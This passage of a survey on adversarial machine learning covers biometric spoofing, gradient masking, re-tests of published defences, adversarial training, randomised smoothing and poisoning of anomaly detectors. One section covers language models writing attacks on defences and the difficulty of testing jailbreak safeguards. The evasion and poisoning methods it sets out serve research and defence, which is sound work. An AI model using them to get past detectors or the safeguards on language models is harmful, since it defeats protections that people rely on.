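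Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, measured how far off it was. The fingerprints were casts in materials such as latex, gelatin and alginate, made with the victim's help. The faces were photographs, on paper or on a laptop screen, and wearable masks. Scores for the fakes generally lay between those of impostors and those of genuine users, and a simple model fitted them well:

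*S*fake = α *S*genuine + (1 − α) *S*impostor

where α varies at random from one attempt to the next. A perfect fake has an α of 1, and a fake with an α of 0 is no better than the impostor's own finger or face. The average α was 0.40 for latex fingerprints and 0.08 for alginate ones, against 0.78 to 0.91 for photographs taken with the victim's cooperation. So the assumption was much further off for fingerprints, the trait that had looked more dangerous.

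They then tested newer fakes that had not been used to build the model. With thresholds set to reject 2% of genuine users, the likelihood-ratio rule accepted 37.8% of impostors with a fake fingerprint and 3.1% of those with a fake face. These figures can't be compared directly with the 70% and 10% from the 2014 experiment, because the data and matching software were different. They still support that experiment's main conclusion, because a system that accepts more than a third of impostors with a fake fingerprint is not secure.

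The assumption that fakes are perfect did mislead designers in another way. Other researchers had modified the likelihood-ratio rule to withstand perfect fakes, but the modified rule accepted 49.8% of the fake fingerprints that had actually been made, more than the original rule did. The size of the difference is uncertain because the standard deviations between runs exceeded 20 percentage points. Still, a defence designed for the worst case is evidently not always the best one against the weaker attacks that occur in practice.

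A tester can vary α to produce a security evaluation curve with the quality of the fake on the horizontal axis, rather than rely on one pessimistic guess. When Biggio and colleagues did this in 2016, their predicted range almost always covered the actual results for the newer fakes.

### Attacks that nobody thought to simulate

A more general objection is that the procedure tests only the attacks that the designer has imagined. Biggio and Roli concede this, writing that simulation deals with "known unknowns", Donald Rumsfeld's phrase, whereas the real threat in many security problems comes from unknown unknowns.

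They also give an example of how a test can go wrong. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own PDF malware detector, an SVM with RBF similarity, using the most aggressive strategy they could think of. It worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they concluded that the detector's nonlinearity made it robust. But the success rate was low because their attack was suited to linear classifiers. The gradient attacks described earlier soon defeated nonlinear detectors of the same kind.

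Biggio and his co-authors have two replies. One is that a simulated worst case still lets a designer compare classifiers, provided that all of them face the same assumptions about the attacker. The spam experiment supports this, since it distinguished eight models that the ordinary test could not tell apart. The biometric results limit this claim, because the classifiers' ranking may change when the assumed attack is much stronger than the real one. The PDF case adds the condition that the attack must suit each classifier under test.

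The other reply is that simulation delays the attacker. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge in their study of SVMs that a proactive designer cannot account for unknown or changing aspects of the adversary. They argue that closing the known weaknesses should still force attackers to spend more time, skill and resources on finding new ones. This is plausible for spam. If a filter fails after 50 changed words instead of 30, the spammer has to change another 20 words in every message without ruining the sales pitch. A simulation can't measure how long the delay would last against real spammers.

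*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) also makes a case for reacting to past attacks. It models a defender who divides a fixed budget among the routes into a computer system, and an attacker who sees how the budget is divided before choosing a route. The reactive defender knows only the routes that attackers have already used and gradually moves money towards them, so it spends nothing on attacks that never come. The paper proves that, over enough rounds, the attacker's return per unit of cost is at most 1 + ε times the return against the best fixed defence, for any ε above zero. This holds even if the designer of the fixed defence knew every route in advance.

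The proof requires that no single attack be catastrophic, that the defender can move the budget without penalty, and that the defender can see past attacks. Spam filtering comes close to meeting these conditions, since one missed message does little harm, users report spam, and retraining takes little effort. A fingerprint lock on a bank vault does not, because one successful impostor may be a disaster and may leave no trace. The model also describes how a manager allocates a budget and, by design, omits the contest over individual weaknesses, so it applies to retraining a classifier only by analogy.

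The two positions overlap. In *Pattern recognition systems under attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) call for using reactive and proactive security together, and Biggio and Roli accept that reacting is sometimes more convenient and effective. They also suggest checking whether real attackers behave as the simulation assumed, and correcting the attack model if they don't. A designer can then use the simulation to choose the first version of a classifier and the observed attacks to improve the next simulation.

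### Software for running the tests

Early testers had to program every attack themselves. Biggio and colleagues published the code and data for their SVM experiments under an open-source licence so that others could repeat and extend them. Biggio and Roli point readers to a web application that generates adversarial examples and checks whether they evade detection. General libraries of attacks followed, including CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, both cited in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018). With such a library, a tester can run a standard attack at a series of strengths in a few lines of code, but must still decide which changes a real attacker could make.

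## Testing defences against attackers who know them

A designer who adds a defence to a classifier has to repeat the security evaluation, which is harder to do well the second time because the defence may stop the simulated attack without making the classifier any safer. Three studies published between 2017 and 2020 re-tested 32 published defences for neural networks and at least partly defeated 30 of them.

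### How a test can report safety that isn't there

The simplest mistake in testing a defence is to use a weak attack, with too few steps, a badly chosen step size or a single starting point, which makes the result unreliable. Testers can also easily attack the wrong target. Suppose a designer adds a detector that rejects suspicious images. If the tester computes altered images against the classifier alone and counts how many the detector catches, the result applies only to attackers who don't know about the detector. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, would try to fool the classifier and the detector together.

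Gradient masking is harder to notice. A defence masks gradients if it removes the information that a gradient attack follows but leaves misclassified inputs within the attacker's reach. In an example without masking, a classifier with a single feature *x* between 0 and 1 computes the score *x* − 0.55 and labels an input malicious if the score is zero or more. An attacker has a malicious input at *x* = 0.62 and may change *x* by up to 0.1. The gradient is 1 everywhere, so the attacker can tell that lowering *x* lowers the score. The attacker lowers *x* to 0.52, and the classifier labels the input legitimate.

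Now the designer adds a step that rounds *x* to the nearest tenth before scoring it, so the score changes only in steps. At 0.62 the gradient is 0 and the attack never changes the input, so the classifier appears perfectly robust in the test. But every input still gets the same label as before, because values from 0.55 upwards round to at least 0.6 and lower values round to at most 0.5. The input at 0.52 still gets through. An attacker could find such an input by guessing, since 15% of the permitted range from 0.52 to 0.72 lies below 0.55, or by computing the gradient as if the rounding were not there.

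Masking can also happen by accident, as it did with the neural networks in the PDF experiment described earlier.

### Detectors that nobody had attacked

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors of adversarial examples from seven papers. They tried each against an attacker unaware of the detector and, where it mattered, against one who knew all its parameters and one who knew only its type and training procedure. Six did much worse than their designers believed, even against the uninformed attacker. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

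One of the designs trained the classifier with an extra class for altered images. The new network recognised 98.5% of altered handwritten digits as altered when the attacker had computed them on the original network. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on the new network, it succeeded every time and needed changes only 10% larger on average.

Another design left the classifier alone and added a separate detection network. Carlini and Wagner merged the two into one function with eleven classes. The first ten scores were the classifier's own scores *Z*ᵢ for the ten digits, and the last was

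*G*₁₁(*x*) = (*D*(*x*) + 1) · max *Z*ᵢ(*x*)

where *D*(*x*) is positive if the detector considers the image altered. Suppose the classifier's highest score is 8. If *D* is 0.5, the eleventh score is 12 and the merged function outputs "altered". If *D* is −0.5, the eleventh score is 4 and the function outputs the classifier's choice. An image to which the merged function gives a wrong digit therefore fools both networks. This attack also succeeded every time, with changes only slightly larger than the unprotected classifier required.

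The formula had to express the attacker's goal in a form that the search could optimise. The attack uses a constant to balance the size of the change against the scores, and no constant works well if the scores vary by several orders of magnitude. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious formula often made a detector look much safer than it was.

They also warned against testing only on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, these two detectors had to flag 40% of ordinary images to catch 70% of the uninformed attacker's images.

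### Defences that hid the gradient

Designers began testing against strong iterative attacks, and some new defences appeared to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference. All nine papers claimed, without proof, robustness against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the defences relied on hidden gradients. The study's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the limits that each defence's paper had set.

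Athalye and colleagues matched each way of hiding the gradient with a way around it:

- Some defences included a step with no usable derivative, like the rounding above. The attacker runs this step normally to compute the output but replaces it with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. If a function *g* cleans up the image before the classifier *f* sees it, and *g*(*x*) is close to *x*, the gradient of *f* at the point *g*(*x*) is a good enough substitute.
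- Other defences altered the image or the network at random, so a single gradient was unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- In some, a long chain of computations made the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker writes the image as *x* = *h*(*z*), choosing *h* so that the chain leaves *h*(*z*) unchanged, and then searches over *z* without having to differentiate through the chain.

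Without the adversarial training that some papers had added, four of the seven defences fell to 0% accuracy under attack, and two others fell to 5% and 9%. The attack only partly succeeded against the seventh, a defence for handwritten digits, which kept 55% accuracy.

The paper also lists signs that should make a tester suspicious:

- an attack with a single step does better than one with many steps;
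- an attack without access to the network does better than one with full access;
- the attack fails on some images even with no limit on the changes;
- random guessing finds errors that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger limit on changes does not make the attack more successful.

Each of these should be impossible if the attack works properly. In the rounding example, the random guesses would have exposed the problem.

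A defence can pass such checks and still mask its gradients. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) suggests that this is true of two defences that generally passed them. Gradient masking also doesn't require a random or non-differentiable step. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks with a fully differentiable denoising stage in front, which kept an accuracy of about 80–90% under a standard gradient attack but could be broken completely by other attacks.

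### Adaptive tests that did not adapt enough

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no designers of defences used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and defeated all of them. Most were no more robust than a baseline model. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

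The new attacks used only well-known tools and were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting it. Others had optimised the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. For example, if a defence rejects images in which the network has too much confidence, an attacker who maximises confidence in a wrong class will produce images that the defence rejects, however good the search is. Five of the thirteen case studies involved problems of this kind.

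One remedy was to alter the attacker's image until the network's internal features for it matched those for an ordinary image from another class, as in the feature-collision poisoning described earlier. This defeats many detectors because the altered image produces features like those of an ordinary one.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that many of the defences made adversarial training, described below, less effective when designers combined the two. The training had used a weak attack, so the network did not learn to withstand a strong one.

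The same faults still occur. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) examines a defence that distorts the scores shown to attackers who can only send queries. Its designers had claimed it could withstand adaptive attacks, but an attack that switched between lowering and raising its objective whenever progress stalled cut accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5%. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that researchers had used fixed attacks and settings to test defences against the reconstruction of training images, even though these defences changed the gradients the attacks depended on.

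### A checklist, a standard attack and a ranking

Carlini, Athalye and seven others had already set out principles for such tests in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They ask testers to begin with the purpose of the test, such as stopping a real attacker or comparing machines with people. Their recommendations, as summarised in *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), include trying random noise, considering broader kinds of attack, tuning the attack's settings and keeping those that do the most damage, and testing the defence on data other than images. In 2022 Maura Pintor and colleagues added indicators of attack failure, meant to reveal when an attack has failed for reasons other than the classifier's robustness.

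Checklists depend on the tester's diligence. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, instead applies the same four attacks to every classifier, with no settings to tune. Three use gradients, while the fourth, the Square attack, uses only the classifier's scores, so a masked gradient does not affect it. Adding a gradient-free attack is the standard remedy for masking, according to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), but such attacks need many queries. When an attacker could change 50 pixels of an ImageNet picture, one gradient-free attack did worse than a gradient attack on three of five models.

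RobustBench ranks published defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected the results for all 186 models in RobustBench's four main tests. The table shows the most robust model in each test, alongside the best accuracy of any ordinary model on unaltered images.

| Images | Largest permitted change | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary model |
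|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Straight-line distance of 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel value | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel value | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

All four leading models use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the internal features of an already trained network. This could interfere with gradient attacks, so it is important to test MeanSparse against an attack adapted to it. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports such a test on a smaller network, using an attack that avoids changes to the suppressed features. This attack did more damage than the standard one, but MeanSparse still improved robustness. The result is good evidence for the technique, though its designers ran the test and did not include the large networks at the top of the ranking.

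A fixed attack can also make a defence look more robust than it is. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes defences that give the network extra "dummy" classes. AutoAttack tries to move the input into any class other than the correct one, so it stops at a dummy class, which is the easiest to reach but does the defender no harm. For another defence, *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found that running AutoAttack with more steps and restarts lowered accuracy by about a further 9%. RobustBench therefore invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack shows signs of overestimating robustness.

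### Adversarial training

The two defences that Athalye and colleagues did not classify as hiding gradients were both forms of adversarial training, in which the designer trains the network on altered images with their correct labels. In the version by Mądry and colleagues, the designer looks for the parameters θ that minimise the worst-case loss ℓ:

θ\* = arg min E[ max ℓ(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ]

where E is the average over the training examples (*x*, *y*) and the maximum runs over all changes δ of at most ε to each pixel value. The inner problem is an evasion attack. For each batch of images, the designer runs projected gradient descent to find damaging changes, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images. With ten attack steps, each update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

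The attack used in training must be strong, because a network trained against a weak one can learn to make its gradients misleading, which lowers the loss without removing the errors. Even with a strong attack, there is no proof that a better one does not exist. The evidence for the defence is that years of attempts have not reduced its accuracy to zero. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for the network by Mądry and colleagues, with changes of up to 0.031 (about 8/255). The 75.28% in the table, at nearly the same limit, shows progress since 2018, but about a quarter of the images are still misclassified under attack.

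The defence also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel found that robust models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design, depending on the test. Protection is also specific to the attack, so a network trained against small changes to every pixel may do badly against large changes to a few. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that the method scales poorly to large models.

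### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, developed by Cohen and colleagues in 2019, comes with a proof. The designer adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. *RRISE* (2026) states the guarantee. If the most common class has a probability *p* above one half, no change with a straight-line length below

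*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is 0.64.

The proof works because moving the image by a distance *r* moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, the class's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ), which stays above one half as long as *r* is less than *R*. The proof assumes nothing about the underlying network and, like the certificates against poisoning, covers every attack up to the stated size.

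The designer cannot know *p* exactly, so they use samples to estimate a lower confidence bound, which leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, *p* is at least 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, and *R* is about 3.8σ. More noise would extend the guarantee but make the images harder to classify. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test images with up to 100,000 samples each took more than 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time. *RRISE* reduces this time by training another network to predict the results.

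A radius of 0.64 limits the total change across all of an image's pixel values. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, it allows a change of about 3 levels out of 255 in each. On an ImageNet picture of the usual size, with 150,528 values, it allows less than half a level. Certified radii are therefore typically smaller than changes that people cannot see.

Some recent certified accuracies are much higher than earlier ones. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) measures the size of an attack as the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. For a sum of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it reports a certified accuracy of 84.3%, against 69.8% for the best earlier method in its comparison. For a sum of 3, the figures are 76.1% and 29.2%. But the new method replaces the network with a linear approximation around each image, so these certificates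 are only as reliable as the approximation.

### Attacks written by language models

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence required its own analysis. Carlini, Rando, Tramèr and colleagues (2025) created *AutoAdvExBench* to test how far language models could do the job. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences of image classifiers and found 46 papers whose code they could still run. These provided 51 implementations, and the researchers added 24 tidier ones from a self-study course. The language model received the code and 1,000 images, and had to write a program that altered the images within a set limit. It succeeded if the classifier's accuracy fell below half its original value.

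Claude 3.7 Sonnet attacked 51 research implementations of defences in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step, and then take many steps. It completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the implementations respectively, so it broke 21% of them. It often got stuck on complicated code or on steps without a derivative. When a gradient was available but misleading, it never found the right correction. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that this version lacked.

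Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the tidy implementations but only 13% of the research code, although both sets contained similar defences. In the conference version published that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations and a combination of agents broke 37%. Successful attacks on some of the defences had been published, and the models might have seen them in training, but giving a model the relevant attack paper did not noticeably help it.

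These results refute the 2020 claim in its general form, and they concern models that are now old. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents working without human help devised algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones at attacking language models. Automated attacks also help defenders. An attempt to break one defence in the first version of AutoAdvExBench cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so a designer can afford to have a model attack a defence before publishing it. A failed attempt would be weak evidence that the defence is secure, since the agents failed on most of the research code.

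### When the attacker's goal has no formula

Adaptive attacks have also defeated language-model safeguards that had passed weaker tests. In a position paper first titled *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that testing these safeguards properly is harder than testing a classifier.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong. If the attacker instead wants a language model to produce "harmful" text, someone has to decide which texts count as harmful. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, but it may count any answer other than a refusal as harmful, or may itself be open to attack. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge scores them can get a nearly perfect score and still miss all the harmful text that the judge misses.

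There is no natural limit on how much an attacker can change a prompt to get a harmful answer, because the answer is harmful whatever the prompt was, whereas an altered picture of a cat must still look like a cat for the classifier's error to mean anything. Some studies also let the attacker retrain the model. This leaves no obvious measure of attack strength for the horizontal axis of a security evaluation curve, and makes it hard to compare two defences tested against different attackers.

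Finding the worst case is harder too. Text consists of separate symbols, so an attacker cannot make the tiny adjustments that gradient methods rely on. Rando and colleagues report that people still found better attacks than automated searches did. The agents in *Claudini* have since improved the automated searches, but testers still have to decide what counts as harm. They must also check that the model remains useful, since a model can be perfectly safe by refusing every request. With commercial systems, the company may change the model between tests without telling anyone.

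Rando and colleagues see little improvement in models' resistance to the worst attacks, which matter more as models become more capable, though they accept that newer models may resist typical attacks better than older ones. They also consider the objection that limits on pixel changes were always artificial and that researchers have finally turned to real security problems. They see value in demonstrating attacks on real systems when the potential harm is clear, but for scientific progress they recommend narrower problems with exact definitions, such as attacks that may add only a fixed number of words. They concede that the equivalent problem for images remains unsolved after a decade.

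## Attacks on anomaly detectors trained without labels

A company that wants to detect intrusions has plenty of recorded network traffic but few examples of the intrusions it will face, so it often can't train a classifier on two labelled classes. It can instead assume the recorded traffic is normal and train an anomaly detector to flag whatever lies too far from it. The training data have no labels, but the detector still marks each input as normal or anomalous, so both evasion and poisoning are possible. This makes anomaly detection the unlabelled problem closest to classification.

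The lack of labels helps the attacker. Poisoning a spam filter to let spam through was unrealistic because users label the training mail. Nobody labels the training data of a network anomaly detector, so Huang and colleagues considered both integrity and availability attacks potentially feasible there.

Some of these attacks are older than the gradient-based poisoning of classifiers. Kloft and Laskov analysed one in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012), a short version of which appeared in 2010. Pavel Laskov later helped develop the attack on support vector machines. Kloft and Laskov described their attack in terms that Barreno and colleagues had developed mainly for classifiers. Biggio and colleagues then followed a 2009 framework by Laskov and Kloft when they expressed the attacker's goal as a quantity to maximise in their general procedure for testing classifiers.

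### Dragging the mean towards an attack

Kloft and Laskov studied one of the simplest detectors. It computes the mean *c* of *n* training points and flags a new point *x* if

‖*x* − *c*‖ > *r*

so the normal region is a sphere of radius *r* around the mean. Because traffic changes over time, the detector updates the mean with every point it accepts and discards the points it flags. The radius stays fixed, since operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms.

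The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious point *A* outside the sphere, and can send new points but not change stored ones. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the current mean, because anyone who can watch the same application's traffic can compute nearly the same value. An attack point more than *r* from the mean has no effect, because the detector discards it. The best attack point therefore lies on the surface of the sphere, on the line from the mean to *A*. Each point moves the mean towards *A*, and the attacker repeats this until *A* falls inside the sphere.

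Let *D* be the distance the mean has moved towards *A*, measured in radii. If the detector keeps all its data, the first attack point moves the mean by *r*/(*n* + 1), the second by *r*/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *m* attack points

*D* = 1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *m*) ≤ ln(1 + *m*/*n*)

and the attacker needs at least *n*(*e*ᴰ − 1) points. With *n* = 100, moving the mean by five radii takes about 14,700 points. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph had already found this exponential growth in 2006.

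A detector that never discards old points also responds more and more slowly to legitimate changes, which defeats the purpose of updating it. It can instead keep a window of *n* points and remove an old point whenever it adds a new one. In the simplest case, every attack point then moves the mean by *r*/*n*, so *D* = *m*/*n*, and the same shift of five radii takes only 500 points. Kloft and Laskov compared four rules for choosing which point to remove.

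| Rule | What the detector removes | Progress of the best attack found |
|---|---|---|
| Average-out | The equivalent of one point at the current mean | *m*/*n* |
| Random-out | A randomly chosen point | *m*/*n* on average |
| Oldest-out | The oldest point | Similar, since the attacker knows which point goes next |
| Nearest-out | The stored point closest to the new one | Proportional to *m*, at a rate that depends on the number of features |

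Nearest-out replaces the stored point closest to the new one, which should hardly move the mean if the two are close. To attack it, Kloft and Laskov divided the space into cells, each containing the positions closer to one stored point than to any other. In each cell they found the permitted position farthest from the stored point in the direction of *A*, then used the best position overall. In simulations with 100 stored points and 2 to 100 features, the mean again moved at a steady rate. This rate was slow with few features but faster than under average-out with many, because the cells grow with the number of features, so a new point can be far from even the nearest stored point.

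### Limits on traffic and false alarms

These results assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Suppose instead that a fraction *ν* of new points comes from the attacker and the rest are legitimate points that still centre on the original mean. When the mean is *D* radii away from its starting point, an attack point moves it forward by 1/*n* of a radius, and a legitimate point pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average. Under average-out, the expected movement per point is

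[*ν* − (1 − *ν*)*D*] / *n*

which reaches zero at *D* = *ν*/(1 − *ν*). The expected shift can never exceed this value, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the mean by about 0.05 radii, and one with half the traffic by one radius. A shift of five radii requires five sixths of the traffic. This is a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound, which only makes the attack slow.

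The calculation assumes that the detector accepts every legitimate point. In practice, some of them fall outside the sphere as it moves, and the detector discards them, so they no longer pull the mean back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit α on the share of legitimate points that the detector may flag. If it exceeds the limit, the operator restores a safe earlier state. The bound then becomes

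*D* ≤ [*ν* + α(1 − *ν*)] / [(1 − *ν*)(1 − α)]

on average. With *ν* = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058 instead of 0.053, so the false-alarm limit preserves nearly all of the original guarantee. To estimate the false-alarm rate reliably, the operator can hold new data for a day, say, before the detector learns from them. The proof also assumes that legitimate data are symmetric along the direction of the attack, which may not hold for every way of measuring similarity.

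Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on web server requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute, and on 69 attacks based on 20 real exploits. The features counted every sequence of three bytes in a request. Building a request with exactly the desired counts is computationally hard, so they joined pieces of ordinary requests in roughly the right proportions. Against a nearest-out detector with 250 training points, the attacker had to replace between 2% and 35% of the points, depending on the exploit. The attack progressed at about half the theoretical rate for average-out, partly because of these approximations.

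The exploits started only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the sphere. At such short distances, keeping all the data barely helps the defender. With 1,000 stored points, covering 0.179 radii takes at least 196 attack points if the detector keeps everything, and 179 if it uses a window. The attacker's share of the traffic matters far more. The theory predicted that the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. In simulations, the attack for the most distant exploit succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. For the closest, it succeeded with 6% and failed with 4.5%. Generating that much traffic may be too difficult at a busy site but easy at a quiet one.

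Kloft and Laskov argue that experiments cannot establish a security guarantee, because security concerns what could happen as well as what happens on average. That is a fair criticism of the simulated attacks on classifiers. But their own bounds apply only to one very simple detector and one kind of attack. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a dissertation, studies three other methods, including the one-class support vector machine discussed below. It estimates how many poisoning points an attacker would need for an attack the defender has not seen, and checks these estimates against real anomalies in standard datasets.

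### Hiding a flood by adding variance

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) poisoned a detector that monitors a whole network for sudden floods of traffic, such as denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a victim with requests. Every five minutes, the detector records the traffic volume on every link in a list of numbers, *y*. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few patterns account for most of the variation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these patterns. Its first component is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation.

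Four components captured most of the variation in 54 link measurements from Abilene, the backbone of a US research network. The detector treats the subspace spanned by these components as normal. It subtracts the average from each set of measurements, splits the result into a part inside the normal subspace and a remainder *y*ₐ, and raises an alarm if ‖*y*ₐ‖² exceeds a threshold. A flood between two places adds traffic to every link on its route. If this added traffic points away from the normal subspace, nearly all of it ends up in the remainder.

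The attacker tries to turn the normal subspace towards the route of the planned flood. Before the flood, the attacker sends varying amounts of extra traffic, called chaff, along that route. Traffic on these links then varies more, and PCA counts some of that variation as normal. Suppose a flood has size 100 and points at right angles to the normal subspace. Ignoring other traffic, it adds 100² = 10,000 to the squared remainder. If poisoning reduces the angle to 30 degrees, the remainder is only 50 and its square is 2,500, so the flood may stay below the threshold.

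Rubinstein and colleagues studied attackers with three levels of knowledge. An uninformed attacker adds a fixed amount of chaff at random times. A locally informed attacker can see the traffic on the link where the chaff enters, and adds more when that traffic is above average. A globally informed attacker knows all traffic, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. The researchers included this unrealistic case to find the limits of the attack. According to an approximate solution, even this attacker should add chaff only on the route of the planned flood.

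They added chaff to one week of recorded traffic, trained the detector on it, and simulated floods on each of 144 routes at every five-minute interval of the following week. They chose the two weeks in which the unpoisoned detector worked best. The table also shows a slower attack in which the attacker adds a little more chaff every week.

| Attack | Data | Added traffic on the poisoned links | Floods missed |
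|---|---|---|---|
| None | Recorded | None | 3.67% |
| One week, locally informed | Recorded | 10% | 28% |
| One week, globally informed | Recorded | 10% | 38% |
| Three weeks, slow growth | Simulated | 5% more each week | 50% |
| Three weeks, faster growth | Simulated | 15% more each week | More than 70% |

An attacker with a 28% chance of success can try again five minutes later, although each failure raises an alarm. Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because with 20% chaff the detector did little better than random guessing at any threshold. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues found in an earlier version of the work, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), that using more principal components didn't help either.

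The slow attack exploits weekly retraining. Before each retraining, the operator removes everything the current detector flagged, but small amounts of chaff get through and make the next detector more tolerant. At growth rates of up to 5% a week, the detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff. A single-week attack needed about 18% more traffic to make the detector miss half the floods. Growth of 5% a week compounds to about 16% by the third week, so the attacker's main advantage is that there is no large jump in any single week.

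Rubinstein and colleagues tested the slow attack on simulated traffic that followed the same pattern every week, because PCA did not work consistently from week to week on the six months of real data. They argue that failure under such easy conditions is strong evidence against the detector. This is reasonable, but an operator cannot use the figures to estimate how many weeks an attack on a real network would take.

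### Replacing variance with a median

PCA is easy to poison because variance depends on squared distances, which give a few extreme values great influence. ANTIDOTE, the defence after which Rubinstein and colleagues named their paper, looks instead for directions with a large median absolute deviation:

MAD = 1.486 × median |*r*ᵢ − median(*r*)|

where *r*ᵢ are the positions of the data along a direction. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3 and the median distance from it is 1. If an attacker changes the 5 to 50, both stay the same, while the standard deviation jumps from 1.6 to 21.3.

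No efficient method is known for finding the best direction exactly, so the defence uses an approximate search called PCA-GRID. It tries a range of angles between the best direction so far and each coordinate axis, then narrows the range and repeats. It also centres the data on a median instead of the mean. The original alarm threshold also had to change, because it assumed that remainders follow a normal distribution and the real ones included too many large values. Rubinstein and colleagues instead used a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values, and fitted it with medians.

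When an attacker had poisoned the training data, ANTIDOTE missed fewer floods than PCA and rejected more of the chaff on nearly all routes through the network. Without poisoning, it performed about as well as PCA. However, the attacks all aimed to increase variance. An adaptive attacker would target the median instead, for instance by adding moderate amounts of chaff in more than half of the time intervals. A few extreme values have little effect on a median, but under the alteration model described earlier, the attacker can change every interval a little.

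### A one-class support vector machine

In the third experiment of their 2014 paper, Biggio and colleagues used their four-step procedure to choose a setting for an intrusion detector. The detector was a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data. It described each network packet by how often each of the 256 byte values occurred in it. The setting was γ in the RBF function described earlier, which the detector used to measure similarity. A larger γ means that each training example influences a smaller region.

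The attacker wanted the detector to learn that intrusions were normal, but could not send intrusions during training because another security program might remove them. Shuffling the bytes of a malicious packet avoids this problem because it makes the packet harmless while keeping its byte frequencies the same. Biggio and colleagues copied the feature values of the malicious test packets into the training set instead of building shuffled packets.

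The detector's training set was 20,000 legitimate packets from one day of a web server's traffic, and its test set was 20,000 legitimate packets from the next day plus 205 malicious ones. Up to 20,000 attack samples were then added to the training set, so the attacker controlled as much as half of it. The detector's performance was measured with the same score as the spam filters'.

Without poisoning, γ = 0.5 did slightly better than γ = 0.01, so it would have looked like the better choice in an ordinary test. Once attack samples made up about 1% of the training data, it did worse, and its score kept falling. With γ = 0.01, performance hardly changed until the attacker controlled more than 30% of the data, and then fell only slightly. The detector with the larger γ forms a small peak of normality around each training example, including the attack samples, so intrusions that match those samples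 score as normal. When γ is smaller, the many legitimate packets determine the overall shape, and a minority of unusual packets has little effect.

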